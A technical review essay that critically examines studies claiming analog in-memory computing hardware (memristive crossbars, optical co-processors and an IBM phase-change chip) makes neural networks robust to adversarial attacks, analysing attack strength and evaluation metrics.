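A column that should carry 10 microamperes but carries 7.4 has a relative shortfall of 0.26. This factor is higher in large crossbars, which have longer wires, and in crossbars with low-resistance devices, which draw more current through the wires. Roy and colleagues built three versions.

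| Crossbar | Size | Lowest device resistance | NF | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-error | 64×64 | 300 kΩ | 0.07 | 90.35% |
| Medium-error | 32×32 | 100 kΩ | 0.14 | 90.42% |
| High-error | 64×64 | 100 kΩ | 0.26 | 88.34% |

The same classifier, a ResNet-20, scored 92.44% on digital hardware.

All of the error in these simulations is systematic. The emulator is a fixed function of voltages and conductances, with no programming or read noise, so the same image gives the same output on every run, and any two chips of one design would be identical. Roy and colleagues mention variation between chips only as something that might hinder attacks further. An attacker on these crossbars has no noise to average out, and one who has the emulator has a complete description of the hardware.

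### The same attacks with and without the hardware

Roy and colleagues ran each attack in two versions. In 30-step white-box PGD, the version that ignores the hardware takes its gradients from the digital network. The hardware-in-the-loop version uses BPDA, which runs the forward pass on the crossbar and uses the ideal matrix product in the backward pass.

The ensemble attack doesn't require the network's weights. The attacker submits images, collects the output scores, and trains three substitute networks of different depths to reproduce them. The attacker then runs PGD against all three substitutes together to produce the adversarial images. One version of the attack uses scores from the digital network, and the other uses scores from the crossbar.

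The results for the high-error crossbar are below, as accuracy under attack.

| Data and attack | Budget | Digital network | Crossbar, attacker ignores it | Crossbar, attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white-box PGD | 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box PGD | 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-100, white-box PGD | 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
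| CIFAR-100, ensemble | 4/255 | 9.88% | 12.59% | 2.17% |
| ImageNet, white-box PGD | 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, the crossbar appears to add 35 points of accuracy under attack, but including the hardware in the attack removes 26 of them. At 2/255, the apparent gain of 17 points falls to little more than one. Both budgets are very small, and none of the three crossbars helped much beyond 2/255, where the digital networks had already lost nearly all their accuracy.

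Roy and colleagues take the remaining 9 points at 1/255 as robustness that holds even when the attacker knows the hardware. The attack was not as strong as it could have been, though, because its derivatives ignored the crossbar's errors. The emulator is itself a small neural network, so it has derivatives of its own, and the real current in column *j* responds to the voltage on row *i* by

$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial V_i} = \frac{G_{ij}}{f_j} - \frac{I_j^{\text{ideal}}}{f_j^2}\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial V_i}.$$

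The attack used only $G_{ij}$, leaving out the second term and the division by $f_j$, which differs from column to column. A better attack would differentiate the emulator and approximate only the step that cuts numbers into 4-bit pieces. Roy and colleagues did not try this, so 28.84% is an upper limit on the crossbar's robust accuracy at that budget.

They also compared the crossbars with existing defences against an attacker who ignores the defence. Stochastic activation pruning did better than the high-error crossbar, keeping 64.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 and 44.85% at 2/255. On ImageNet, random resizing and padding kept 44.3% at 1/255, against 10.3% for the crossbar. Athalye and colleagues broke both of these existing defences, though with larger budgets. A defence can therefore do well against an attack that ignores it and still fail completely against a better one.

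The ensemble attack is the hardest result to reconcile with a defence based on secrecy. The attacker needed only the output scores of the network on a crossbar, not the weights or device parameters, and accuracy fell to 1.27%, far below the digital network's 18.91%. The crossbar may make the classifier more vulnerable, or its scores may have happened to produce better substitute networks. In the second case, images made with those substitutes would break the digital network just as easily, but Roy and colleagues report no such test.

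### What the Square attack measured

The crossbars looked strongest against Square. With 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Square reduced the digital network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.29%, while the medium-error crossbar kept 73.79% and the high-error crossbar 71.18%. Because Square uses no gradients that the hardware could disturb, Roy and colleagues conclude that the hardware must change the classification itself.

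In this test, however, the attacker sent all queries to the digital network, and the crossbar received only the finished images. The search stops as soon as the digital network misclassifies the image, so a finished image tends to lie just past that network's decision boundary, where a slight change in the boundary can put it back on the correct side. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.05 when the search stops, and the crossbar's errors shift that lead up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5. The crossbar then misclassifies the image only 54% of the time. If the attacker had continued until the lead was 1, the rate would be 98%. The large gain against Square may mostly reflect this early stopping.

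In the adaptive version, the attacker queried a crossbar directly. Simulating the crossbars is so slow that Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries per image, on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The digital network kept 67.50% accuracy and the medium-error crossbar 66.60%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. So the crossbar was no harder to attack than the digital network, but the attack was weak. The digital network's accuracy had fallen to 9.29% under 1,000 queries at half the perturbation budget, and nobody knows how accurate the crossbar would be under an attack of that length.

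### Using the wrong crossbar model

An attacker may know that the target is analog but be wrong about the details of its hardware. Roy and colleagues tested this by running white-box PGD with the high-error crossbar in the loop and feeding the resulting images to all three crossbars. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255.

| Target crossbar | Attacker ignores the hardware | Attacker uses the high-error model |
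|---|---|---|
| Low-error (NF 0.07) | 17.56% | 43.45% |
| Medium-error (NF 0.14) | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| High-error (NF 0.26) | 54.98% | 28.84% |

(The discussion in the paper gives 0.60% for the first entry. Its results table has 17.56%, and 0.60% is the table's figure for ImageNet.)

Using the high-error model made the attack on the low-error crossbar much weaker than using no model, but it strengthened the attack on the medium-error crossbar. The non-ideality factors may explain this. A digital network is equivalent to a crossbar with a factor of zero, which is 0.07 away from the low-error crossbar, while the high-error model is 0.19 away. For the medium-error crossbar the distances are 0.14 and 0.12, so the high-error model is slightly closer. In all three rows the closer model gives the stronger attack. Three crossbars are too few to establish a rule, and two designs with the same average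 shortfall could still distort a gradient differently.

A defender cannot rely on the attacker guessing the hardware wrong, because an attacker who is unsure can prepare one adversarial image with digital gradients and another with each plausible crossbar model, then submit them all. The low-error crossbar would have at most 17.56% accuracy against such an attacker, however misleading the high-error model is.

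### Gradients from the mapped network

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a simpler simulation. They folded the effect of wire resistance into the stored conductances and added Gaussian variation of 10% to each device. This gives an ordinary network with altered weights, and nothing in their description suggests that they redrew the variation at each read. The simulation therefore combines systematic error with fixed noise, and an attacker can compute the altered network's gradients exactly.

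They attacked the mapped network in two ways. The first attack computed gradients on the original software network and fed the finished images to the mapped network. The second used the mapped network's own loss. Both appeared to do less damage than the same attack on the software network, by more than 10 points in most comparisons.

Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute this to gradient obfuscation. On a crossbar the output current contains an error γ, so the gradient changes from that of $I^{\text{ideal}}$ to that of $I^{\text{ideal}} - \gamma$. This change can explain why software gradients fail, but not the attack on the mapped network. That network computes $I^{\text{ideal}} - \gamma$, so its gradient is the right one to follow.

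Much of the apparent gain may come from the paper's metric, adversarial loss, which is accuracy without attack minus accuracy under attack. A network that falls from 90% to 5% has a loss of 85 points, and one that falls from 75% to 5% has a loss of 70, although both are equally inaccurate under attack. Larger crossbars had lower accuracy without attack and also smaller losses, which the paper counts as robustness. For a VGG8 network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 2/255, the loss was 83.66 points in software. When the attack used gradients from the mapped network, the loss was 71.78 points on 16×16 crossbars and 67.92 on 64×64 crossbars. These differences alone do not show that the mapped networks classified more images correctly under attack.

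The attack that used the mapped network's own gradients was also weaker than it should have been. On the 16×16 crossbars at a budget of 32/255, it lowered accuracy by 73.92 points, while images made with software gradients lowered it by 78.41 points from the same starting accuracy. So for at least 4.49% of the images, a harmful change existed within the budget that the white-box attack failed to produce. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

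### A hidden optical layer

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, made secrecy the purpose of the hardware. They used an optical co-processor from the French company LightOn, which shines light through a material that scatters it. A row of ones and zeros *x* controls the incoming light, and a camera measures the brightness that comes out:

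$$m = |Ux|^2.$$

*U* is a large matrix of random complex numbers determined by the material. It stays the same between runs, but nobody has a record of its values, so an intruder who takes over the host computer will not find them there.

The team placed this layer after the convolutional part of a VGG-16 image classifier. Backpropagation cannot pass through the layer because nobody knows *U*, so they used direct feedback alignment instead. They multiplied the error at the network's output by a different, known random matrix and used the result, called a synthetic gradient, to train the layer below. This works because the trained weights gradually adapt to the synthetic gradient until it points roughly in the direction of the true gradient.

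For the white-box attack, Cappelli and colleagues ran PGD with the same synthetic gradients. They also tried BPDA, replacing the step that turns values into ones and zeros with a smooth function, and *U* with a new random matrix. The network with the optical layer kept 20 to 40 points more accuracy than the ordinary VGG-16, and BPDA was no more effective than synthetic gradients. They conclude that hiding parameters protects against BPDA, unlike hiding only gradients. But BPDA depends on a substitute that resembles the original, and a new random matrix does not resemble *U*. Its failure shows that the defence hinders an attacker who knows nothing about the matrix, but gives little information about an attacker who has measured it.

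Tests of the separate parts show that little of the other robustness comes from secrecy. The strongest black-box attack, a combinatorial search with up to 15,000 queries, always succeeded eventually against the ordinary network, but succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images with the optical layer in place. The random matrix alone gave almost no protection against this search. Turning the values into ones and zeros cut the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the two together cut it by 40. A digital chip can do both operations, and the team simulated the optical layer for all the black-box tests. Against attack images made on another network, the training method alone accounted for the robustness, and adding the random matrix reduced it.

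The white-box result therefore depends on how hard *U* is to measure. With direct access to the processor, Cappelli and colleagues took 72 minutes to recover a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs to a relative error of 32%. Reducing the error to 8% would take 19 hours, because the time grows with the inverse square of the error. The white-box tests used a matrix about 240 times smaller, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Calibration takes up some of the time saved by the smaller size, but a day with the processor would probably be enough to measure the matrix.

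The mathematics does not offer much protection at that size either. If light enters at only two positions *a* and *b*, the brightness of one output is

$$|u_a + u_b|^2 = |u_a|^2 + |u_b|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(u_a^{*}u_b).$$

Lighting one position at a time gives the first two terms, and subtracting them from the measurement with both positions lit gives the third. The terms for all pairs determine the output and its gradient for every possible input, even though the absolute phase of the light stays unknown. With 512 input positions, this takes 512 single measurements and 130,816 pair measurements, each of which records all 8,000 outputs at once. A faint signal and an 8-bit camera would make these measurements inaccurate, so practical methods use brighter patterns.

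The later attempt to break the defence came from largely the same team. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, put the optical layer on top of nine networks that already had adversarial training, since they found that hidden parameters alone fall short of it. They then gave the attacker an imperfect copy of the matrix,

$$U' = \alpha\,U \odot M + (1-\alpha)R,$$

where *R* is an unrelated random matrix, α sets the precision, and the mask *M* selects the columns that the attacker has partly recovered. As α and the share of known columns rose, the attack became effective quite suddenly. According to the team, the best existing recovery method stays on the safe side of that transition, where the network still does better than it did without the optical layer. This is the most direct test of the secret so far. It used a single gradient attack, though, and came from the makers of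 the processor. Better recovery methods could also push an attacker past the transition, and the network's accuracy would then fall sharply.

*ROPUST* also gives a reason to be careful about crediting the hardware. The networks with the optical layer resisted the Square attack better than the originals, but removing any one of the layer's components made no difference. Retraining an ordinary final layer on unaltered images, without any optics, produced the same gain, which the team could not explain.

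Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the whole system except for a key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. The optical matrix has some of the properties of a key, because the owner can replace it by changing the wavelength of the light and then retraining only the classifier. A crossbar's systematic error has none of these properties, because it is the same in every chip of a design. An attacker can buy a chip and study the error, and the manufacturer cannot change it without changing the circuit.

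### Attacks that exploit a chip's own variation

Fixed noise is more like a key because it differs between chips, but an attacker who measures it gains more than a corrected gradient. In *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated networks on resistive memory. Their attack adds changes to at most ten pixels, chosen where each chip's deviations make the network most sensitive. It succeeded on nearly 100% of images against networks with adversarial training. A version with the same extra step but no data about the chip did only slightly better than PGD, so most of the improvement came from knowing the chip's deviations. The comparison with PGD itself is less clear, because Lv and colleagues limit how many pixels change but state no limit on how much each one changes.

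They also found that device variation can weaken a network against an ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 49.68% accuracy under attack in digital form and 30.90% on the simulated memory. Its accuracy without attack rose from 85.11% to 91.13%. Hardware errors are unlikely to raise accuracy, so a more likely cause is the extra training that made the network tolerate device variation. That training may also have undone part of the adversarial training, so the 19-point loss does not cleanly measure the effect of the variation.

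*Exploiting device-level non-idealities for adversarial attacks on ReRAM-based neural networks* (McLemore, Sunbury and colleagues, 2023) also treats device errors in resistive memory as an aid to the attacker. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* does the same for hard faults, such as cells stuck at one value. All of these attacks need information about the individual chip. That information may be difficult to get in a data centre, but the owner of a phone or camera has physical access to the chip.

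### Whether attacks transfer between chips

Variation between chips could still protect a fleet of devices if an attack on one chip failed on the others. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) tested this in simulation. The simulated chips differ in their analog-to-digital converters, whose switching levels shift slightly during manufacture and then stay fixed. These shifts reduce accuracy, so the team briefly retrained each chip's weights, which made the chips differ further.

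The attack was Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest input change that causes a mistake. The table shows the accuracy of one chip running a VGG-8 network on CIFAR-10, for the largest and smallest converter errors in the study.

| Where the attacker made the images | Large converter errors | Small converter errors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.39% | 91.46% |
| Original digital network | 73.95% | 74.40% |
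| This chip's weights, run digitally | 83.43% | 51.22% |
| A second chip, in the loop | 62.10% | 64.30% |

With a larger network, DenseNet-40, images from the second chip left accuracy at 85% to 87%. Attacking the chip directly reduced its accuracy to 0% for both networks. An attacker who copied the chip's weights but not its converter errors did well when those errors were small and badly when they were large, because large errors made the chip behave quite differently from the digital copy.

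Huang and colleagues conclude that differences between chips strongly suppress transfer, but their choice of attack, Carlini-Wagner, favours that result. It searches for the smallest harmful change and, like Square, stops just past the decision boundary of the chip it is run on. Small differences in another chip can then undo the change. The usual way to improve transfer is a setting that makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin, but Huang and colleagues do not mention using it.

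Attacks that use their whole budget transferred better between the crossbars of Roy and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, ensemble images made for the high-error crossbar reduced accuracy to 1.27% there, 1.45% on the medium-error crossbar and 1.95% on the low-error one. White-box PGD transferred well to the medium-error crossbar, where accuracy was 31.78%, and less well to the low-error one, where it was 43.45%. The ensemble attack was also somewhat weaker on the low-error crossbar on CIFAR-100, leaving 8.54% accuracy instead of 2.17%. These crossbars differ in design but carry the same weights, while the chips of Huang and colleagues share a design but carry different weights, so the results of one study may not hold for the other's hardware. A fair test would run PGD at a fixed budget, averaged over several chips, against a chip the attacker has never measured.

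Commercial incentives are another reason to doubt that variation between chips will protect a fleet. Manufacturers want to train a network once and program it onto every chip, and hardware-aware training exists largely to make that possible. The better it works, the more alike the chips behave on ordinary images. They could still differ on adversarial images, but a perturbation with some margin is more likely to work on all of them. Retraining for each chip, as Huang and colleagues do, keeps the chips more distinct, but the manufacturer must pay for it on every chip sold.

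## Attacks on a physical phase-change memory chip

Roy and colleagues only simulated their crossbars, and the errors were entirely systematic. A physical chip also has fixed noise, fresh noise and drift. Lammie and colleagues attacked such a chip at IBM, first with adversarial images made on a software model of the chip, and later by running the attack on the chip itself. Both attacks succeeded less often than attacks on a simulated digital accelerator. The team concludes that analog in-memory computing is inherently robust, even when the attacker has full access to the hardware.

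### The chip and its network

The IBM HERMES Project Chip has 64 cores, each with a crossbar of 256 × 256 cells, so it holds 4,194,304 weights. Each cell has four phase-change devices, two for positive weights and two for negative ones (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022, *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*). Each input is a voltage pulse whose length encodes its value, and every output line has its own analog-to-digital converter.

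Le Gallo and colleagues measured the chip's errors by programming random weights onto each core, sending in 2,048 random input vectors, and calculating which weights would best explain the outputs. Part of the error is weight error, the difference between these fitted weights and the intended ones. The team attributes the rest, called the residual, to read noise, leakage, wire resistance and slightly nonlinear converters. When they stored each weight in one device, weight errors made up nearly all of the total. Using up to two devices per weight reduced the weight errors, and the residual became noticeable. The chip's products were then about as precise as those of a digital processor with 3- to 4-bit weights. A ResNet-9 on the chip classified 92.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.67% in software.

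Lammie and colleagues programmed the chip with a later method from the same group, described in *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos et al., 2023). The method adjusts a core's devices by gradient descent until the core's products on random inputs are close to the ideal ones, instead of tuning each device to its own target. This improved the accuracy of a ResNet-9 on two phase-change cores by 1.26%.

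The network under attack was also a small ResNet for CIFAR-10. The team trained it in floating-point arithmetic and then retrained it with random weight errors of 8%, a figure from hardware measurements. The chip computed the matrix products, and everything else ran in floating point.

### Five platforms and three attacks

The first experiment compares five ways of running the network.

| Platform | Accuracy without attack | Where the attack images came from |
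|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | The same network |
| Hardware-aware network in software | 87.80% | The same network |
| Simulated digital accelerator | 86.56% | The same accelerator |
| Software model of the chip | 84.85% | The chip model |
| Physical chip | 84.31% | The chip model |

The digital accelerator runs the hardware-aware network with weights rounded to 4 bits and no random errors. The chip model adds programming noise, read noise and noise at the column outputs, all fitted to measurements.

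The three attacks are PGD, Square and OnePixel. OnePixel changes only one or a few pixels but may change them by any amount. Like Square, it searches using the network's output scores, without gradients. For each attack, Lammie and colleagues varied the number of iterations and the size of the permitted change, and left all other settings at a software library's defaults. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call poorly tuned settings a common pitfall in such tests, and they redesigned PGD to avoid failures caused by a bad step size. The step size matters even more on noisy hardware.

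The team alternated attacked images with the originals, so that drift affected both equally, and repeated every evaluation on a noisy platform ten times.

All three attacks succeeded most often on the original network, followed by the hardware-aware network in software, the digital accelerator, and the physical chip. Success rates on the chip model were close to those on the physical chip. The gain in robustness from hardware-aware weights in software agrees with *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025). The digital accelerator's advantage over that software network is harder to explain by noise, since the accelerator has none. Its rounding may have made the attacker's gradients less accurate, or the difference may come from how the study scores an attack.

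### What the success rate leaves out

Across the five platforms, the more accurate a platform is without attack, the higher its attack success rate.

*Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* gives the usual reason for scoring only the images that a network gets right beforehand: changing a prediction that was already wrong is not a meaningful failure of robustness. But this means that each platform has its own set of images. To compare platforms on the whole test set, the success rate has to be converted:

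$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx \text{accuracy without attack} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

(The two sides differ slightly on a noisy chip, which can get an image wrong before the attack and right afterwards.)

Lammie and colleagues checked whether the success rate depends on accuracy by attacking one software network at several points in its training. They judged the success rate sufficiently independent of accuracy, except when accuracy is very low. The last column below shows the formula applied to their PGD results.

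| Training epochs | Accuracy without attack | Success rate of PGD | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.98% | 77.45% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 64.46% | 86.31% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 88.39% | 85.34% | 13.0% |

The network trained for one epoch has the lowest attack success rate and would count as the most robust by that measure, but it classifies the fewest images correctly under attack. Between 10 and 100 epochs, the attack success rate barely changes, while the share of images classified correctly rises by about half.

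The same conversion affects the comparison between the chip and software. At an attack success rate of 50%, the hardware-aware network classifies 43.9% of all images correctly in software and 42.2% on the chip, so the chip needs a lower attack success rate to match the software's accuracy.

| Success rate against the hardware-aware network in software | Correct under attack | Success rate at which the chip draws level |
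|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.2% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 43.9% | 47.9% |
| 80% | 17.6% | 79.2% |

An attack's success rate can fall even if no image becomes harder to attack, because the images that a noisy chip misclassifies without an attack tend to be near a decision boundary, where images are also easiest to attack. Suppose the software network classifies 878 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 439 of them, a success rate of 50%. If the chip already misclassifies 35 of those 439 before the attack, it starts with 843 correct images and the attack succeeds on the remaining 404, or 47.9%. The other 439 images survive the attack in both cases. On this chip, the effect can lower the success rate by at most about 4 points compared with the hardware-aware network in software, so it cannot fully explain a larger gap.

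Fresh noise also biases the score against the chip, because the score compares one run on the original image with another on the attacked image. If the chip classifies an image correctly on 90% of runs, a correct first run will be followed by a wrong second run 10% of the time, even if the attacker changed nothing, and the score counts this as a successful attack. Running the unaltered image both times would measure this background rate.

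Drift again shows the problem with the score. In simulation, Lammie and colleagues found that robustness tended to increase during the week after programming, while accuracy without attack fell from 87.06% to 80.87%. With that drop in accuracy, an attack success rate that started at 50% would have to fall to 46.2% just to keep the same number of images correct under attack.

### The diagonal summary

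To compare the five platforms, Lammie and colleagues plotted the attack success rate for each on a grid, with the number of iterations on one axis and the size of the change on the other. They drew a line from the weakest corner to the strongest and kept only the values along it. They call the resulting curve the envelope and compare platforms by which curve is lower.

The diagonal makes five grids easy to compare, but iterations increase with budget along it, so it leaves out attacks with a small budget and many iterations. These combinations matter most for a defence because an attacker with a small budget is free to use many iterations. The curve therefore doesn't give robust accuracy at a fixed budget, which would require the most successful attack at that budget over all iteration counts.

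This particularly favours noisy hardware. Noise disturbs PGD most when the attack has few steps to average over, as at the lower end of the diagonal. The attack on a deterministic network is also weak there, but it follows accurate gradients. The gap between the curves could therefore shrink if the attack ran for the full number of iterations at every budget.

### Fixed or fresh noise, in the weights or at the outputs

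To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues simplified the chip model to one kind of noise at a time, either in the weights or at the column outputs, and either fixed or fresh. They then searched for the size at which each kind of noise reduced the network's accuracy without attack by the same amount. The sizes below are standard deviations in the model's units, so only the fixed and fresh values for the same location are comparable.

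| Type of noise | Size for a loss of 5 points | Size for a loss of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Weights, fresh | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Outputs, fixed | 0.389 | 0.470 |
| Outputs, fresh | 0.410 | 0.493 |

Matching the accuracy usefully removes most of the problem with the success rate. At an accuracy loss of 5 points, output noise protected the network better than weight noise, and fixed noise protected it as well as fresh noise.

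The second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that randomness protects the chip. Once the fixed noise is drawn, the network is deterministic. Fixed weight noise slightly changes its weights, and fixed output noise adds a constant to each column, like a random bias term. An attacker with access to that same network can compute exact gradients without averaging over noise. If noise worked by disrupting the attack, fixed noise should protect much less than fresh noise.

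Fixed noise can protect as well as fresh noise if the attack images are made on one draw of the fixed noise and tested on another. In both cases, the test noise then differs from the noise used to make the images, and it hardly matters whether it stays constant afterwards. Suppose an attack leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.5, and a new draw shifts that lead up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 84% of the images still work on the new draw, whether it is fixed or fresh, while all of them work on the original fixed draw. The preprint does not say which draw the attacks used. It says that attacks were made and tested on the same platform, which could mean the same simulated chip or only the same chip model.

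The noise may also have barely disturbed the attack. PGD's steps could have averaged out most of the fresh noise, leaving both kinds of noise with the same effect on classification. That effect might be real robustness, or it might come from vulnerable images dropping out of the score. Testing fixed noise on the draw used for the attack and again on new draws would distinguish these explanations. If the protection disappears on the original draw, it came from the attacker not knowing the chip's errors.

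The team attributes the advantage of output noise to how each error depends on the input. The error from noisy weights grows with the input, while output noise stays the same size, so output noise can swamp a weak signal that weight noise would leave mostly intact. They conclude that this dependence and the size of the noise matter most, and that the noise's location has a negligible influence. The experiment cannot support the conclusion about location, because all the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did, so the effects of location and input dependence cannot be separated.

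Output noise also seems poorly suited to disturbing gradients, because it leaves its own layer's derivative unchanged and can affect the gradient only through the values passed to later steps. Weight noise changes the derivative directly, so if disturbed gradients were the main cause of the robustness, we would expect weight noise to do at least as well.

On the real chip, some of this output noise may be predictable, because the chip model counts wire resistance and other small circuit effects as random. Le Gallo and colleagues found that their residual error grew when currents reached the less linear part of the converters' range. An attacker could calibrate for such an error. Other teams also divide the errors differently. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models on analog hardware, fits a similar model to measurements from several chips:

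$$y = x(W + \epsilon_W) + \epsilon_Y .$$

Here the weight error $\epsilon_W$ includes leakage and random telegraph noise, and the output error $\epsilon_Y$ covers converter errors and short-term fluctuations. Lammie and colleagues instead include leakage paths through the array in the output error. The finding that output noise protects best therefore depends partly on which errors a modeller counts as output noise.

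The physical chip was more robust than the model with only weight noise and less robust than the model with only output noise, although it lost less accuracy than either (4.11 points instead of 5). In further simulations that mixed the two kinds of noise, all tuned to lose about 5 points of accuracy, attacks became steadily more successful as the share of weight noise rose. Weight noise alone, at levels that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points, gave a much smaller gain in robustness than the chip did.

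### An attack with the chip in the loop

The first experiment attacked the chip with images made on its model, so the attacker never measured the chip's own programming errors. In the second, Lammie and colleagues gave the attacker full access. For PGD, they assembled a gradient from measurements:

1. They estimated the weights actually stored on the chip. Each crossbar computed 2,000 products with random inputs, and a fit found the weights that best explained the results.
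2. They ran the current version of the image on the chip and recorded the inputs to every layer and the final output scores.
3. They built a copy of the network in ordinary software, called a proxy graph, and replaced its weights, layer inputs and output scores with the estimated and recorded values.
4. They ran backpropagation through this copy in floating-point arithmetic. Wherever the chip's computation has no useful derivative, as in rounding, they treated the step as the identity function.
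5. PGD used the gradient to change the image, and the process returned to the second step.

This is BPDA with a measured set of weights. The fit in the first step solves

$$\hat G = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{2000} \| G x_b - \tilde y_b \|_2 ,$$

where $x_b$ is an input vector and $\tilde y_b$ the noisy output that the chip returned. A crossbar column has at most 256 unknown weights, and 2,000 measurements are far more than the fit needs, so most of the fresh noise cancels. If the inputs have a standard deviation of one, the error in each estimated weight is only about 1/42 of the noise in a single output. The fit thus removes most of the bias that fixed noise would otherwise cause.

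The measurement is also quick. Le Gallo and colleagues timed one input to a ResNet-9 layer at 1.52 microseconds, so 2,000 products take about 3 milliseconds of computing time. The attack is slower because each step must wait for the previous gradient, and the conductances drift while it runs. Lammie and colleagues point out that the attacker can estimate the weights again.

Images made this way fooled the chip more often than images made on the chip model, so some of the robustness in the first experiment came from the difference between the model and the chip. Attacks made and tested on the chip model succeeded slightly less often than those made and tested on the chip. All of these attacks succeeded less often than attacks made and tested on the digital accelerator. The team repeated the comparison with OnePixel, which needs only the chip's output scores, and again found the analog hardware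 harder to attack.

### The missing average

The fit averages the noise in the weights, but the rest of the gradient comes from a single noisy run at each step. That run determines which ReLUs are on and how far the correct class is ahead, and both affect the gradient. The preprint does not describe using EoT, which would address this by averaging over repeated runs of the same image. The team used the ten repetitions mentioned above only to measure how often finished images worked on the chip, not to improve the images.

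An attacker with full access could run each image 25 times per step and average the gradients, which would be practical on a network of this kind. A convolution over a full 32 × 32 image needs 1,024 matrix-vector products. Even if all eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-9 worked at that resolution, which overstates the work, one run would take about 12 milliseconds at the speed that Le Gallo and colleagues measured. An attack with 100 steps and 25 runs per step would therefore need about half a minute of computing per image. Moving data on and off the chip would add to this, but an attacker interested in a few images could accept the delay.

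Nobody knows how much averaging would have changed the result. The gain might be small if the attacks already used many small steps, because PGD averages across its steps. It should be largest for attacks with few iterations, which in the diagonal summary are also the ones with small budgets. For OnePixel, the attacker would average the output scores instead of gradients.

An attacker with the assumed access could therefore have mounted a stronger attack. The measured success rate is a lower limit on what an attacker with the chip could achieve, and the gap between the chip and the digital accelerator is not yet evidence that the chip would withstand a well-designed attack. The experiment also leaves out more accurate models of the chip's converters. Lammie and colleagues mention learned hardware models such as GENIEx but did not use them because they need a lot of data from the individual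 chip.

### The case for the chip

Lammie and colleagues make a stronger case that the chip resists attackers with less access. The team could easily record the inputs to each layer because their own software controls the chip, but someone who can only submit images to a remote service cannot. An outsider might have to probe the voltages on the board or infer the values from side channels, and relying on indirect signals would make the attack less effective. The chip offers some protection against such attackers without extra hardware or changes to how it is trained or programmed. Two of the three attacks used no gradients, so a faulty gradient cannot explain all of the difference, although noisy output scores may have misled those attacks too.

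They also argue that images made to fool one analog chip are specific to it and so of little use in a large-scale attack. Their own data only partly support this. Images made on the chip model fooled the physical chip about as often as they fooled the model, even though the model cannot have shared that chip's programming errors. Access to the chip improved the attack but wasn't necessary. An attacker with a good model of the design could probably fool many chips with the same images, though less reliably than they could fool a single chip they had measured in advance.

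Lammie and colleagues accept that dedicated defences may be more effective, and their study includes no adversarially trained network for comparison. They also expect the protection to shrink as devices improve. That may take some time, because in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues still describe accurate programming of conductances as difficult. As an alternative, Lammie and colleagues suggest adding output noise on purpose, including to other kinds of accelerator. The protection would then come from the added noise and would not be specific to analog hardware.

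### Larger networks in simulation

The chip model allowed tests on networks too large for the chip. The first network was an image classifier for iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. Without an attack, it correctly classified 60.09% of images in software and 57.66% on the chip model. The platforms ranked in the same order as before under all three attacks, with the chip model the most robust.

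The second was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, some 30 times the chip's capacity. Its task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy without attack was 86.20% for the original model, 85.72% after hardware-aware training, 82.69% on the digital accelerator and 81.96% on the chip model. The last two are close enough that the difference hardly distorts a comparison of attack success rates. If attacks on the digital version succeed 50% of the time, the chip model has the same accuracy under attack when they succeed 49.6% of the time.

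Changing a sentence without changing its meaning is harder than changing an image invisibly. Lammie and colleagues used GBDA, a gradient-based attack that adjusts the probabilities of possible replacement words instead of building a single altered sentence. A penalty based on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, keeps the result close to the original. Across a range of penalties and iteration counts, the attacks succeeded less often on the chip model than on the other platforms.

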